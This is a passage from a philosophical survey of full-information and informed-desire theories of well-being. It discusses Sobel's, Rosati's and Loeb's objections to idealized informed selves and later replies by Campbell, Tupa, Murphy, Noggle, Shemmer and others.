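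Even if a theorist stipulates that Hanna+ remembers exactly how strong Hanna's delight was, Hanna+ still has to decide how much that delight counts, given that it depended partly on Hanna's ignorance. Some people would think less of it for that reason, and others would envy it. Hanna+'s reaction will depend on her character when she judges, and it is unclear which of her lives has formed that character. Depending on which one has, she will judge her travels as a villager would or judge the village as a former ship's cook would.

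If all of her lives contribute equally, it is doubtful that she has any settled outlook from which to prefer one to another. Sobel worried about "uniting the experience of all lives we could lead into a single consciousness". Bramble quotes this passage in *From Valuing to Value*, a review of the 2016 book in which Sobel reprinted the paper. Sobel also held, in a sentence that Murphy quotes, that the limitations a full information account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Hanna cares about the supper partly because she has seen few places and will see only so many harvests. Someone who remembers thousands of complete lives no longer has these limits, and she may not care about things as Hanna does. Campbell calls this the problem of a contextless chooser.

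Hanna+ could try to avoid these problems by judging each life before her memories return. But then the villager and the interpreter would give separate verdicts, each knowing nothing about the other's life. The theorist would again have preferences formed in ignorance, with two sets of them to reconcile.

### Four objections of unequal strength

Summaries of the paper usually present it as four objections. These are that informed versions of a person at different times will give conflicting verdicts, that her recollections will be distorted once her memory returns, that the process of becoming informed will drive her mad, and that she will conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. The objections rely on different premises, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

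#### Distorted recollection

The objection about recollection is the strongest of the four and completes the elimination, but it also depends on the most premises. If descriptions were enough, or if living one life did not spoil the experience of another, nobody would need the amnesia model and its faults would not matter. The objection also assumes that a person who recalls a life from a very different perspective is not well enough placed to assess it.

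This argument is strong because making Hanna+ cleverer does not help. She needs to know about cities to compare the lives, but part of what she has to appreciate is not knowing about them. Still, this conflict doesn't prove that she will get the comparison wrong. People often recall a state of mind they can't return to, such as a childhood fear of the dark, and they seem able to say something sensible about how bad it was. As Gwern points out, Sobel's arguments do not seem to show that an informed self will err, which would be very hard to prove. They show at most that she may. Whether this is enough depends on how strictly one reads premise 2's requirement that she make no errors.

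#### Conflicting verdicts

The objection about conflicting verdicts, which Sobel called the problem of too many voices, does not depend on either of the claims about experience. People's values change as they grow older. Campbell gives the example of Susan, who is now fifty. A theorist could give full information to Susan as she was at five, as she was at twenty or as she is now, and the three informed selves may rank her possible lives differently. The objection assumes that full information would leave at least some of these differences in place and that the theory requires a single ranking.

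The theorist could give priority to Susan's verdict at one moment, but the choice of moment looks arbitrary. There is some reason to choose the end of her life, when she will have the most experience. But Campbell notes that Susan at fifty still has many possible futures, and so many possible final selves, who may also disagree. The theorist could instead combine the verdicts, but this requires a rule for trading one off against another. The theorist could also claim that all fully informed versions of Susan would agree. That would solve the problem if it were true, but Sobel thought it unlikely, and it would need a substantial defence.

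This objection is harder to escape than the one about recollection, because it would remain even if the amnesia model worked perfectly. But it does less damage, because a theorist can accept that two lives are incomparable where the informed selves disagree about them, as another reader of *Against utilitarianism* suggested. For Hanna this is quite believable. The disagreement is a serious problem only if it extends to cases where one life is plainly better, and the objection alone gives no reason to expect that.

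#### Better off dead

Hanna+ is perfectly rational and has a vast range of experience. Sobel suggested that someone in her position might view her actual self as most people would view their own future after an accident that severely damaged their minds. Hanna+ might then wish Hanna dead. Such a wish is not always absurd, since death is sometimes better for a person. The worry is that Hanna+ would form it because Hanna's life is so much worse than her own, even if Hanna's life is perfectly good.

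This objection depends on the informed self being far above the actual one and judging by the distance between them. Like the objection about conflicting verdicts, it does not depend on whether people must live lives to assess them. It applies most directly to ideal advisor theories like Railton's. Even there, its effect is limited, because Hanna+ could consider both the village and the travels wretched and still rank them correctly. But her comparison of either life with death would become unreliable, and a consequentialist who has to decide whether a life is worth living at all would need that comparison.

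#### Madness

The objection about madness is the weakest. It applies only to the amnesia model, and it rests on a psychological guess that a mind like Hanna's would break down on remembering thousands of lives. A theorist can reply by adding sanity to the improvements that turn S into S+. Sobel answered that any informed self similar enough to the actual person to set the standard for her good might go mad, in which case requiring sanity would leave no suitable candidate.

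This answer has some force, but it no longer depends on madness, since every improvement on the list makes S+ less like S. Gwern leaves both madness and the wish for death out of his reconstruction, calling them obvious anthropomorphisms. This seems fair for madness, but it is less fair for the wish for death, because a full information account describes an improved version of a particular human being, who might well keep the human habit of judging by comparison.

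### Why the paper is hard to use

Sobel's argument works by elimination, and he later doubted that his list of alternatives was complete. He is a subjectivist, someone who thinks that things have value because people value them. In a postscript to the 2016 reprint of the paper, he wrote that it was no longer clear to him that subjectivism requires one consciousness to hold so much experience and knowledge. A series of comparisons between two possible futures at a time might be enough, and they would not have to cover every pair.

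This means Hanna+ would only have to hold the village and the travels in mind, which makes the contextless chooser and the danger of madness much less worrying. But the conflict between knowing and not knowing about cities arises even with two lives, so the problem of distorted recollection remains. Bramble, who thinks the 1994 paper contains the most serious objection to subjectivism in thirty years, doubts that anyone could build a reasonably detailed ranking out of such comparisons.

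Sobel's other suggestion in the postscript is to avoid comparing lives altogether. A theorist could work out how far a person's preferences are satisfied within one life and take the result, say 74 percent, as the measure of how much that life benefits her. Sobel calls such theories "isolatable". They don't require anyone to remember the village and Lisbon at once. But Hanna's preferences in the village are those of someone who knows of nothing else, and she might score very highly because she wants so little. Bramble objects along these lines that a person's preferences about how her life is going can hardly be authoritative if she does not know a great deal about the other lives she might have led. This seems right to anyone moved by the case of the orphan monk, and it suggests that isolatable theories avoid Sobel's argument by giving up much of what made full information attractive.

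The paper is also difficult to use because brief summaries tend to leave out its premises. Its main difficulty for informed preference theories is that some lives include an ignorance that the informed self is not allowed to have. Without the claims about experience, the argument seems to be only that human brains are too small for so much information, and the natural reply is to imagine a bigger brain, which doesn't address that difficulty. The objections to amnesia are even harder to understand on their own, since a reader who hasn't followed the elimination cannot tell why anyone would propose such a strange device. Even a careful summary can have this effect. One reader of *Against utilitarianism* found the opening parts of the argument highly implausible and asked whether Gwern had skipped the reasoning for them. Gwern answered that he had removed the examples to get at the logical structure.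 But much of the support for this argument comes from its examples, because nobody can derive the claim that some lives must be lived to be assessed from anything more basic. Readers who accept that claim do so because of cases like Hanna's.

The least settled question is how accurate the informed self has to be. In the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, one reader imagined Alice, who spends her one day of life reading a good book, and Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Alice's life is obviously better, the reader wrote, so it cannot be true that nobody can judge lives. The reply was that one can also see at a glance that certain computer programs will halt, although Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell this for every program. The reply is logically fair, since premise 2 concerns all of a person's possible lives and a single failure breaks it. But the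 comparison also shows that such a failure might matter little, because programmers get by without a general method. The ministry could likewise get by with an informed self who is reliable about most villagers and unsure about Hanna.

Gwern rejects the demand for an informed self who never errs, because he thinks it would count against nearly any moral theory. Campbell accepts a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. Whether a theorist can relax the demand depends on what she uses the informed self for. In the constitutive use, there is no separate fact about Hanna's good for Hanna+ to be wrong about. Hanna+ could err only by responding to something other than the village life as Hanna would live it, and a theorist who tolerated that error would let Hanna's good depend on a misunderstanding. In the epistemic use, an occasional mistake is acceptable, but the theorist needs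 some idea of how often Hanna+ is mistaken and about which lives, and she cannot estimate either from Sobel's argument.

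## Rosati and Loeb in 1995 on whether the informed self could exist and speak for us

Sobel asked how Hanna+ could learn what each of her possible lives is like and still compare them. In January 1995, six months after his paper and in the same journal, Rosati argued that learning about the lives is only part of the difficulty, because a person also needs the right character to appreciate them. She also asked why Hanna should care what Hanna+ wants. Loeb, also in 1995, asked the more basic question of how much information counts as full.

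### A bird's-eye view of one's own lives

Someone choosing between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business, may feel that she would choose well if she could see both lives at once. Rosati calls this standpoint a bird's-eye point of view. A single individual, fully informed about her possible lives, could occupy it, and it would include every point of view she would have while living them.

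The standpoint therefore has to contain all the others and belong to the person who is choosing. Rosati doubts that it could do either. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she first argues that such an informed self, if possible, might have no authority over the actual person, and then argues that it is not possible. This section covers the argument about possibility first because it is closer to Sobel's.

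In an early note in her paper, Rosati cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard on a related problem. Economists have long doubted that anyone can compare one person's gain in utility with another's loss, since there is no obvious common scale. Gibbard defends a nineteenth-century view, which he finds in Sidgwick among others, that the same problem arises within one person. Hanna the villager and Hanna the interpreter would differ about as much as two strangers do. If the ministry's economists cannot compare Hanna's gain with her neighbour's loss, it is unclear why they could more easily compare her two lives just because both would be hers.

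### Why a life takes a certain character to appreciate

Living a life is not always enough to appreciate it. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, gives the example of someone too shy to enjoy being a stand-up comedian. If his informed self tries comedy while just as shy, he will hate it and learn only that comedy is miserable for a shy man. He might have loved it if he had overcome his shyness. The theorist gives S+ information so that S won't miss good things through ignorance, but S can miss them just as easily through shyness. So the theorist has some reason to improve S+'s traits as well as his knowledge.

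The theorist then has to decide which traits to give S+. Noggle points out that if S+ became more spiritual, a life of asceticism and meditation might appeal to him, but if he became more worldly, he might want an MBA. The theorist can judge a belief by whether it is true, but she has no such neutral test for a personality. If she picks the traits that let him enjoy what is really worth enjoying, she assumes an answer to the question the theory was meant to settle. To avoid favouring one character, it seems she would have to make S+ consider his options from the point of view of every character he could develop and every world view he could adopt.

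A defender might object that the theory never required A+ to take on another character. Noggle himself remarks that the theory in this extreme form is partly the creation of its critics, especially Rosati. Railton asked for knowledge and imagination, and he could treat "comedy while shy" and "comedy after overcoming shyness" as separate options, each with its own facts. That is a fair way to describe the options, but to assess the second one, A+ must appreciate the stage as a confident man would, and for that he again needs another character.

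Norlin explains why Rosati thinks no single advisor could have all these characters. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between being attentive and sympathetic to other people and living in "resolute obtuseness" determines which of her sensibilities develop and which wither. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change her character to suit each, and Rosati thinks she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference between them.

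One of Rosati's examples is a person, whom I'll call Vera, who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. If Vera stays as she is, she will enjoy saying what she thinks, and it will hardly occur to her that anyone minds. If she becomes more sympathetic, she will have closer friendships and will often keep her criticisms to herself. A sympathetic advisor can't enjoy Vera's bluntness as Vera does, because she sees the friends wince, while an obtuse advisor can enjoy it but can't see what the closer friendships offer.

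Shemmer treats this as the same objection as Sobel's, since both hold that experiencing an event from one point of view excludes experiencing it from a conflicting one. The objections overlap, but the obstacles differ. Hanna+ has trouble with the village because she knows about cities, whereas Vera already knows that friends can feel hurt and could say so if asked. Two advisors with exactly the same memories of both her lives might still disagree about them because the friends' hurt moves only one of them. So even if the amnesia model gave Vera+ perfect recollections, Rosati could still ask what sort of person has them.

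#### A mind with room for both characters

The phrase "for normal people" in Norlin's summary is important because he thinks Rosati never shows that the advisor is impossible. He thinks she can only insist that trying to imagine such a being leads to vexing problems. Good novelists seem to do a little of what she doubts is possible when they write an obtuse character from the inside on one page and a sympathetic one on the next. Rosati's argument, as Norlin presents it, doesn't rule out a mind without human limits that could do this perfectly, keeping both points of view complete and letting neither affect the other.

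But such a mind would contain two rankings of Vera's lives, and the theory requires a single ranking. This is not a problem if both characters prefer the same life. Even an obtuse person may not want to end up alone, so if Vera is going to lose all her friends because of her bluntness, both characters may agree that she should change. If they disagree, the mind needs some further concern to decide between them, and no fact about either life determines what that concern should be.

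Noggle suggests that the ideal desires are those that would be strongest in the ideal observer. This seems sensible as long as one character has all the desires. It is harder to apply when the desires belong to two characters, because someone then has to compare how strongly the obtuse Vera delights in candour with how strongly the sympathetic Vera is horrified by it. This is Gibbard's problem again, and giving the observer a larger mind does not provide a scale for the comparison.

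So Rosati's claim that one person can't combine the perspectives depends on human psychology, but her doubt about what the advisor's preference would rest on does not. The doubt applies only to choices where the characters disagree, but these probably include the choice between a religious life and a secular one, which is the kind of choice that makes people want a bird's-eye view.

### Whether her wishes should matter to Vera

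Suppose the difficulties are solved and Vera+ exists. She understands both lives and has a settled preference for Vera to become more tactful. Vera may still ask why that preference should matter to her.

This question arises from the internalism that Railton also accepted, which requires a person's good to connect with what can move her. Rosati's problem is how to state this connection. If a thing could be good for Vera only when she already cared about it, she could never overlook something good for her through ignorance. But if it were enough that some altered version of her would care, almost anything could be good for her, since some head injury would presumably make her want to collect bottle caps.

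Rosati's requirement falls between these. In a passage Shemmer quotes, Rosati says that the information that you would desire something under the specified conditions must have "pull for you", even if the thing itself still doesn't appeal to you. Suppose a woman has never liked opera, and a friend who knows her well tells her that she would love it after three good performances. Opera still bores her, but the news may make her buy a ticket. Telling her about the blow to the head would have no such effect, because she doesn't think a head injury would make her a better judge of bottle caps.

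The question is whether full information is more like the three operas or the blow to the head. Vera+ has to empathize with Vera's friends to grasp how uncomfortable Vera makes them, and Vera lacks that empathy. Hearing that she would want to be tactful if she felt what they feel may not move Vera. Norlin compares her to a person who hates chocolate and has no reason to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want it.

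The pie comparison makes Rosati's case look easier than it is. The chocolate-obsessed self has different tastes but hasn't learned anything, whereas Vera+ needs her empathy to learn something true about Vera's friends. Vera could accept that she is missing something and still refuse the advice because she would rather know it the way one knows a statistic. It isn't obvious that she would be making a mistake. Norlin considers it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors want for them, and doesn't pursue it further.

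The worry predates 1995. Noggle quotes Mark Johnston, who wrote in 1989 that a person who learns how her valuation differs from an ideal observer's may reply "So what?" without showing contempt for reason or value. Murphy compares the worry to a complaint about Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls derives his principles from what people would agree to in an imaginary situation, and Ronald Dworkin questioned whether such an agreement could bind actual people, who never made it.

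Contracts, though, bind people because they consent to them, whereas a doctor's advice can have authority over a patient who never agreed to follow it. The advice needs some connection with what the patient cares about, such as staying alive. So the comparison with contracts shows less than it seems to, and Rosati's case has to rest on the lack of such a connection.

#### What might break the connection

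Vera might say that the fully informed person isn't really her. Rosati considers this reply but doesn't rely on it. She allows that the informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, and that its reactions can still have authority if its standpoint addresses the concerns that led us to seek a bird's-eye view.

She is more worried about how becoming fully informed would change a person. The process would alter Vera's personality so much that she couldn't be sure it hadn't given her traits she finds repugnant. Someone who had lived out thousands of lives, with all their bereavements, might have become callous. Vera would then have good reason not to take Vera+'s advice about a funeral, even though Vera+ would know better than anyone alive what one is like.

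According to Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati also objects that a full information account identifies a person with their current motives, which may conflict with their personal ideals. For example, a timid man who admires courage wants to know what kind of person to be, and an account that starts from his timidity seems to start in the wrong place. Beaulieu replies that the man's ideals are among his motives too. This seems right, but it leaves open how much weight his admiration should have against his timidity.

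Even if Vera+ were free of human mental limits, with perfect memory, unlimited imagination and no risk of going mad, Vera could still ask why she should care what Vera+ wants. She would have more reason to ask, since Vera+ would be even less like her. Rosati's own language suggests making the informed self less idealized. She writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Norlin concludes that her arguments apply only to accounts on which the informed self knows all there is to know. He thinks Rosati might accept an account on which the person knows all that she is capable of knowing. Such a self would be close enough to Vera for its opinions to interest her.

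The argument does depend on internalism, as Shemmer points out, and not everyone accepts it. Sarch (2010) identifies five independent arguments that Rosati gives for internalism about a person's good, and rejects them all. If something can be good for Vera even though she is incapable of caring about it, her indifference to Vera+ is no objection to what Vera+ wants for her.

An informed preference theorist can't easily make use of this. Internalism was one of the main reasons for preferring such a theory to an objective list, and if she gives it up to preserve Vera+'s authority, she needs a new reason for consulting Vera+. Someone who treats Vera+'s wishes only as evidence can give up internalism, just as Vera's blood pressure is evidence about her health whether or not she cares about it. But then the wishes would be evidence of a good that doesn't consist in what Vera or Vera+ wants.

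### Loeb on how full the information must be

In one of his opening examples, Loeb says his desire to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard would diminish if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. The information seems to improve his desires. Full information theorists reason from cases like this, where someone learns one thing, to the case of someone who knows everything. Loeb doubts that these theorists can say what such a person is. He distinguishes full information theories by what they count as full information, and he raises difficulties about how much there is to know, the effect of stopping at current science, and whether there are any definite facts about a human being who knows everything.

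#### How much there is to learn

If "full" information means all information, the would-be lifeguard needs to know about the hours, the sunburn and the drownings as well as the salary, and the same sort of thing about every other life he could lead. A person who chooses between two options each week for sixty years has 2^3,120 possible sequences of choices. That number has 940 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about eighty. No human being could learn what all these lives are like, even from one-line summaries.

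Whether a fact would change what he wants depends on what else he knows. The low pay may put him off until he learns that he will inherit a house by the beach. So a theorist who limits the requirement to the relevant facts, meaning those that would change what he wants, can't identify them one at a time. She would have to consider the facts in combination, and forty facts form more than a trillion combinations.

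This part of Loeb's case depends the most on human limits, because a big enough mind could take in all the facts without sorting them first. The later charge that critics imagine the informed self as too human is also strongest here. A bigger mind would not make it easier for us to find out what it would want, but a theorist who uses the informed self only to define a person's good never claimed that it would.

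#### Stopping at the science of the day

A theorist who wants an informed self that could exist may follow Brandt and require it to know only what current science and public evidence support. That self has much less to learn, but a person's good then depends on when they live. On this theory, smoking may have been good for a smoker in 1850, when nobody could have warned of lung cancer, and bad for a descendant with the same constitution in 1990.

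Judging everyone by the science of the speaker's time would not help either. A doctor in 1990 could then say that smoking was bad for the man in 1850, but a doctor in 1850 who said the opposite would also have been right. A limit to public evidence also excludes private facts. The philosopher's wife may have decided, without telling anyone, to leave him if he takes the lifeguard's job. Her decision is not publicly accessible, but it may matter more to him than the salary.

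These problems do not depend on human psychology, since even a mind of unlimited power would be wrong about tobacco if it had only the science of 1850.

Norlin's suggestion, to require all that a person is capable of knowing, does better here than Brandt's limit. The smoker could have understood that tobacco causes cancer if somebody had told him, so the fact counts even though nobody had discovered it. But people can't always learn together all the things they could learn separately. The philosopher might be able to gain a thorough knowledge of beaches or of universities but not both, and what he wants may depend on which he gains. The theorist has to choose between these bodies of knowledge or combine them, and combining them may take a mind that no human has.

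#### What an impossible person would want

The theorist must then imagine a human being who knows more than any human being could, and ask whether there is a fact about what he would want. On David Lewis's account of conditionals, "if A were true, B would be true" is true, roughly, when B holds in those situations, among the possible ones where A holds, that are most like the actual one. This works well for the salary, because the most similar situation in which the philosopher knows what lifeguards earn is one where he has looked it up and is otherwise the same man.

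It is much less clear which situation in which he knows everything is most like the actual world. He might have an enormous brain, or an ordinary brain connected to a vast store of records, or the laws of nature might be different so that ordinary neurons hold more. None of these situations is plainly more like the actual world than the others, and he might be bored with people in one and fascinated by them in another. There may therefore be no fact about what he would want from his career, and a theory that defines his good by such a fact would give no answer.

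It would be worse if no possible situation contained such a person, as Rosati's argument about perspectives would imply if it fully succeeded. On Lewis's account, a conditional about something strictly impossible is true whatever follows the "then". It would then be true that the philosopher would want to be a lifeguard, and also true that he would want not to be. Some philosophers reject this part of the account, but they have to say which impossible situation is the relevant one.

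A defender can point out that physicists reason about impossible things, such as frictionless surfaces. They can do so because they have a theory of how a sliding block behaves as friction decreases, and its predictions approach a definite value. Railton hoped for a comparable theory of how desires change as beliefs improve. Until someone has one, we cannot tell whether the philosopher's desires would settle as his ignorance shrank or keep changing as he learned more.

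Lifting the limits on human psychology doesn't help this time, because the problem is that they can be lifted in many different ways. A being for whom complete knowledge is normal would have perfectly definite desires, but it is hard to see why those desires should have anything to do with the philosopher's good. Noggle lists Loeb with Rosati and Sobel among the critics who ask how a person's well-being could consist in satisfying the desires of an almost godlike being.

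Still, the indeterminacy need not affect every choice. A theorist could say that something is good for a person only if his informed self would want it for him on every reasonable way of filling in the description. A man about to drink poison would presumably get the same advice whether his informed self is the enormous brain or the vast store of records. The philosopher thinking of becoming a lifeguard might get different advice in the two cases.

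## Replies to the objections, 1997 to 2011

If a philosopher's possible informed selves disagree about whether he should become a lifeguard, a theorist can conclude that neither career is better for him. This reply gives up a complete ranking of lives, which Sobel thought the theory needed. Other defenders instead gave up the claim that some lives can be judged only by living them, the demand for full information, or the usual reading of Railton's formula.

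### Settling for a rougher ranking

According to the incomparability reply, one life is better for a person than another if all her acceptable informed selves prefer it, and the two lives are incomparable if these selves disagree. Incomparable lives are not equally good. A small pay rise for lifeguards would make lifeguarding better if the two careers were equally good, but if the careers are incomparable, the informed selves may still disagree after the rise.

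Such a ranking is at least consistent. If each informed self has consistent preferences, and they all prefer a to b and b to c, then they all prefer a to c. But adding another informed self can reduce the number of pairs on which they all agree, and can never increase it. If ten of them ranked lives at random, they would all agree on only one pair in 512 on average. The informed selves of a single person would agree much more often, though perhaps not about the choice between a religious life and a secular one.

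The reply is also awkward for the ministry deciding about the road. If Hanna's two lives are incomparable, the economists can't record a gain or a loss for her. They can't record a zero either, because that would treat the lives as equal, and a small payment to Hanna would then make the road good for her.

Campbell is more optimistic. He thinks that when people can't say which of two experiences felt better, the experiences are simply too close to call. Someone might hesitate between an hour of playing catch with their son and a good Thai meal. But if the meal gets worse, with a hair in the food, then a rude waiter, then far too much spice, playing catch eventually becomes clearly more satisfying. Campbell concludes that the two experiences were already on the same scale. But someone who believes in incomparability can also accept that a bad enough meal is worse than playing catch. Both views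 predict that people will hesitate over a range of meals, so the example does not decide between them.

Campbell's procedure for ranking lives uses the amnesia model. The informed self lives each life as often as it likes and then compares every pair. A life gets two points for each win, one for each tie and none for each loss. The points are needed because ties are not transitive. The informed self may notice no difference in satisfaction between lives X and Y, or between Y and Z, but find X clearly more satisfying than Z. X then scores three, Y two and Z one, so X ranks first, Y second and Z third.

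The procedure avoids part of Sobel's objection about recollection, because Hanna+ only has to remember how strong Hanna's delight at the supper was. She does not have to decide how much that delight should count, given that it depended on ignorance.

But this works because Campbell ranks lives by how satisfying they feel from the inside, not by what the informed self wants. A person's most satisfying life, he notes, might be that of a serial killer, which most people, if idealized, would hopefully not want for themselves. His informed self therefore provides evidence about a quantity that exists independently of it, and small errors do no harm. Campbell concedes that without such a quantity the problem of too many voices would return, and he knows of no adequate solution to it. Informed preference theorists who hold that the informed self's preferences constitute welfare face this problem,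 because they have no independent quantity to appeal to.

### Judging a life without living it

In his 2006 doctoral thesis, *Development and Defense of a Desire-satisfaction Conception of Well-being*, Anton Tupa argued that people can assess a life without having lived it, because propositional knowledge, the kind that sentences can express, is enough. Someone who has only read about durian, a strong-smelling fruit, may know a great many propositions about it but not what it tastes like. Tupa doubted that knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense."

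This is partly right. Two people can know what durian tastes like while one loves it and the other can't bear it, so knowing the taste is different from having an opinion of it. But Sobel needs only the weaker claim that experience affects what people want. Noggle observes that someone may believe her friends when they tell her, truly, that opera would enrich her life, and still have no desire to go. If her informed self had only this belief, it might not want opera for her either, in which case the theory would imply that opera was not good for her.

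Tupa could add to the description that she would love opera once she had heard some. An informed self who wants her to enjoy herself would then want her to go. This seems fine for opera and durian, but it helps less with the harvest supper. There, Hanna's own rating needs correcting, and a corrected rating would already contain the verdict that Hanna+ was supposed to supply. Without any rating, Hanna+ has only bare facts to judge from, and Velleman's objection applies.

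Tupa also complained that Sobel demands more accuracy than people achieve even in their most reliable everyday judgments. This complaint does not depend on his view of experience, and it seems fair if the informed self is a source of evidence.

In his 1997 thesis, Beaulieu defended a less drastic position against Rosati, arguing that a good enough memory would let an informed self appreciate conflicting points of view. A man who was devout until he was thirty and then lost his faith can recall what prayer was like for him, so he is better placed to judge a religious life than someone who never believed. With a perfect memory he would be better placed still. But he now remembers prayer as an unbeliever. A devout man who remembered a period of unbelief just as well might rank the two lives the other way round, so memory can provide both points of view without determining which should prevail.

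Beaulieu also answered Rosati's worry that becoming fully informed would change a person's motives for the worse, holding that the changes would be beneficial. If "beneficial" means good for the person, the theorist must show this without relying on the informed self, whose authority is in question. If it means only that the new motives would no longer rest on mistakes, the claim is much easier to believe, but Vera could accept it and still fear that a thousand bereavements would make her callous.

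### Asking for less information

By the late 1990s, most defenders of desire theories agreed that welfare depends on the desires a person would have under better conditions. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, rejected this view and returned to actual desires. He accepted that Sobel's and Rosati's objections threaten theories that require full information, but noted that a theory with a more modest requirement might escape them. Still, he thought theorists had no good reason to turn to hypothetical desires at all.

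Murphy considers two reasons they might give. One is that actual desires give the wrong results when people have false beliefs, and he replies that the simple theory has a principled way to handle such cases. The other is that a desire caused by a false belief is defective and should not count, but Murphy sees no reason to discount it. Suppose a woman takes up the cello because she wrongly believes her grandmother played it, and ten years later she loves the cello for its own sake. It would be strange to say that playing does her no good because of how she came to want it.

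Noggle explains how the simple theory could handle ignorance, in an argument he associates with Murphy. Dave is lonely and would be much happier with a cat, but it has never occurred to him to get one. He does not want a cat, but he does want companionship, and having a cat would be a way of having it. The theorist can therefore say that a person benefits when he gets what he wants, or anything that amounts to getting it. This explains why a cat would be good for Dave without mentioning what he would want if he knew more.

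Noggle thinks the theorist has reintroduced hypothetical desires under another name. He points out that desires depend on how a person thinks of their objects. Someone who doesn't know that the morning star is Venus may want to see Venus and complain when a friend wakes her to look at the morning star. Likewise, wanting companionship is different from wanting a cat. This is true, but it doesn't seem to undermine Murphy's position. The woman who sees the morning star has seen Venus, which is what she wanted, whether or not she knows it. Dave gets companionship from his cat, and the theory never required him to want the cat.

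Noggle's argument is stronger in cases where the person has to change first. Opera might satisfy someone's desire for good music if she had the right education. If education plus opera counts as getting what she wants, it is hard to say which other changes should count. Noggle imagines a man who wants a minor political career and could have one by converting to extreme racism and rising through the Ku Klux Klan. The principle seems to imply that this would benefit him. Murphy could answer, as Heathwood does about the cherry pie, that the conversion would satisfy one desire but frustrate many others, such as his desire not to become a racist.

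The simple theory survives, but it relies heavily on people having suitably general desires. Gardening may give the orphan monk what he already wants if he wants absorbing work, but if his only desires concern the monastery, the theory provides no basis for recommending the garden. A theorist could credit everyone with a general desire for enjoyment, but if she appealed to it in every hard case, her theory would be difficult to distinguish from hedonism.

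#### Correcting only what is not central

Noggle agrees with Murphy that a person's welfare must rest on her own motives, but he thinks some correction is unavoidable. He asks how much a person can change before her corrected desires stop being hers in the relevant sense.

Noggle describes a person's beliefs and desires as a web. Near the centre are her deepest convictions and projects, along with basic motives such as those for food, love and self-esteem. These shape how she interprets everything else. Nearer the edge are her passing whims and her beliefs about what is in front of her. A change preserves her integrity, in his sense, if it leaves the centre intact, so that she can still identify with the person she becomes. He can imagine events that would turn him into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi, but he could not identify with the neo-Nazi, whose concerns are opposed to his own.

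On Noggle's theory, only the outer parts of the web should be corrected. Dave can learn about cats and remain the same person in every way that matters to him. This gives Noggle an answer to Rosati, who asked why anyone should care what her informed self wants, because the corrected desires serve concerns she already has. It also helps with Loeb's doubt about whether there is a fact about what the informed self would want. Noggle compares guessing what he would want after a radical transformation to guessing what he would want after a lobotomy. If the centre stays fixed, enough of the person remains to make the question answerable.

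Noggle admits that no sharp line separates the centre of the web from its edge. He also discusses Rosati's example of a man, whom he calls Randy, who has organized his life around Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness. Randy is lonely because people find him rude and dogmatic. If friendship is also one of his central values, he can't fully satisfy both values, and he may have to ask what sort of person to be. Noggle thinks this question is no longer purely about welfare, and he compares it to choosing which game to play. A chess player can ask which move is best, but she can't use the rules of chess to decide whether to play draughts instead.

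This means the theory does not cover the hardest comparisons, including the comparison between very different lives that Sobel had asked for. When lives differ that much, Noggle thinks people typically appeal to moral ideals or to ideals of an admirable life. Hanna the villager and Hanna the interpreter would probably develop different central concerns, so the ministry could not treat the choice between their lives as simply a matter of Hanna's welfare.

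False central beliefs are a further problem. Suppose a sick woman has built her life around the conviction that all medicine is poison. Correcting it might destroy her integrity, but leaving it alone would imply that refusing an easy cure could be good for her. Noggle could reply that she also wants to live, and that this desire is just as central. But she would then be divided in the way Randy is, although it seems obvious that the cure would be good for her.

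### Advice that a person could accept

Shemmer asked what Railton's informed self wants when it wants the actual person to want something, rather than trying to reduce the informed self's knowledge. He required an answer on which the advice is reasonable and determinate. The informed self must also be able, at least in principle, to justify the advice to the person or to someone the person has good reason to trust. Shemmer regarded this last requirement as a minimal form of respect for autonomy.

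Shemmer's first example is a man about to drink what he thinks is gin but is really bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. Read literally, Railton's formula makes it good for him to leave the glass alone if his informed self wants him to want to leave it alone. But his beliefs and plans all favoured drinking, so if he suddenly lost the desire without learning anything, his mind would have changed for no reason he could understand. Shemmer thinks no reasonable adviser would wish this on him except in an emergency.

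The informed self might instead imagine that the man has all of its information. His change of mind would then make sense, but he would be identical to his informed self, and Railton's formula was meant to distinguish what is good for each of them. Shemmer next supposes that the man knows only that his informed self wants him to leave the glass. He could then change his mind out of trust, but the informed self would still have no standard for deciding what to recommend.

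On Shemmer's fourth reading, the informed self may want the man to have a desire only if it would be rational for the man to adopt it on learning that his informed self advises it. This depends on whether the informed self could justify the desire to the man or to someone the man could trust. Shemmer thinks this is the only coherent reading, and he adds in a note that it can avoid Sobel's and Rosati's objection to full information.

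Shemmer's account gives sensible results when a desire rests on a factual mistake. If a man wants to drink from a glass without knowing that it holds petrol, his informed self could show him evidence of the petrol, and he already wants to stay alive. The result is different for a man who has eaten only chocolate ice cream and whose informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. According to Shemmer, tasting vanilla caused that preference without justifying it. The man's informed self can't give him a reason to want vanilla unless it serves some goal he already has or should have.

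One might object that the man would like vanilla better too if he tried it. Shemmer replies that this objection either appeals to pleasure, which a desire theory is supposed to explain, or relies on a preference the man doesn't have. It also wouldn't help if his informed self reported that mango gives exactly the delight the man once felt when eating another food. He may want that delight again, but nobody can check that the two feelings are the same.

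The informed self's tastes can also change, since each moment of life brings new experience. If its advice changed with its tastes, what is good for the man would be indeterminate. Shemmer concludes that the advice must be based on the goals the man has or should have, and on publicly available information about how to achieve them.

This produces some strange results. Shemmer imagines being in the mood for an action film and going to see the latest James Bond. The film is a good one of its kind, but while watching it he finds that he wants something subtler, and he has a terrible time. It seems obvious that he would have been better off at a drama. But no fact available beforehand would have given him a reason to change his mind, so his informed self couldn't reasonably have wanted him to choose the drama. Shemmer leaves readers to decide whether to reject the theory or revise their idea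 of welfare. If they revise it, a person's good will depend on her current desires and on those she has good reason to acquire.

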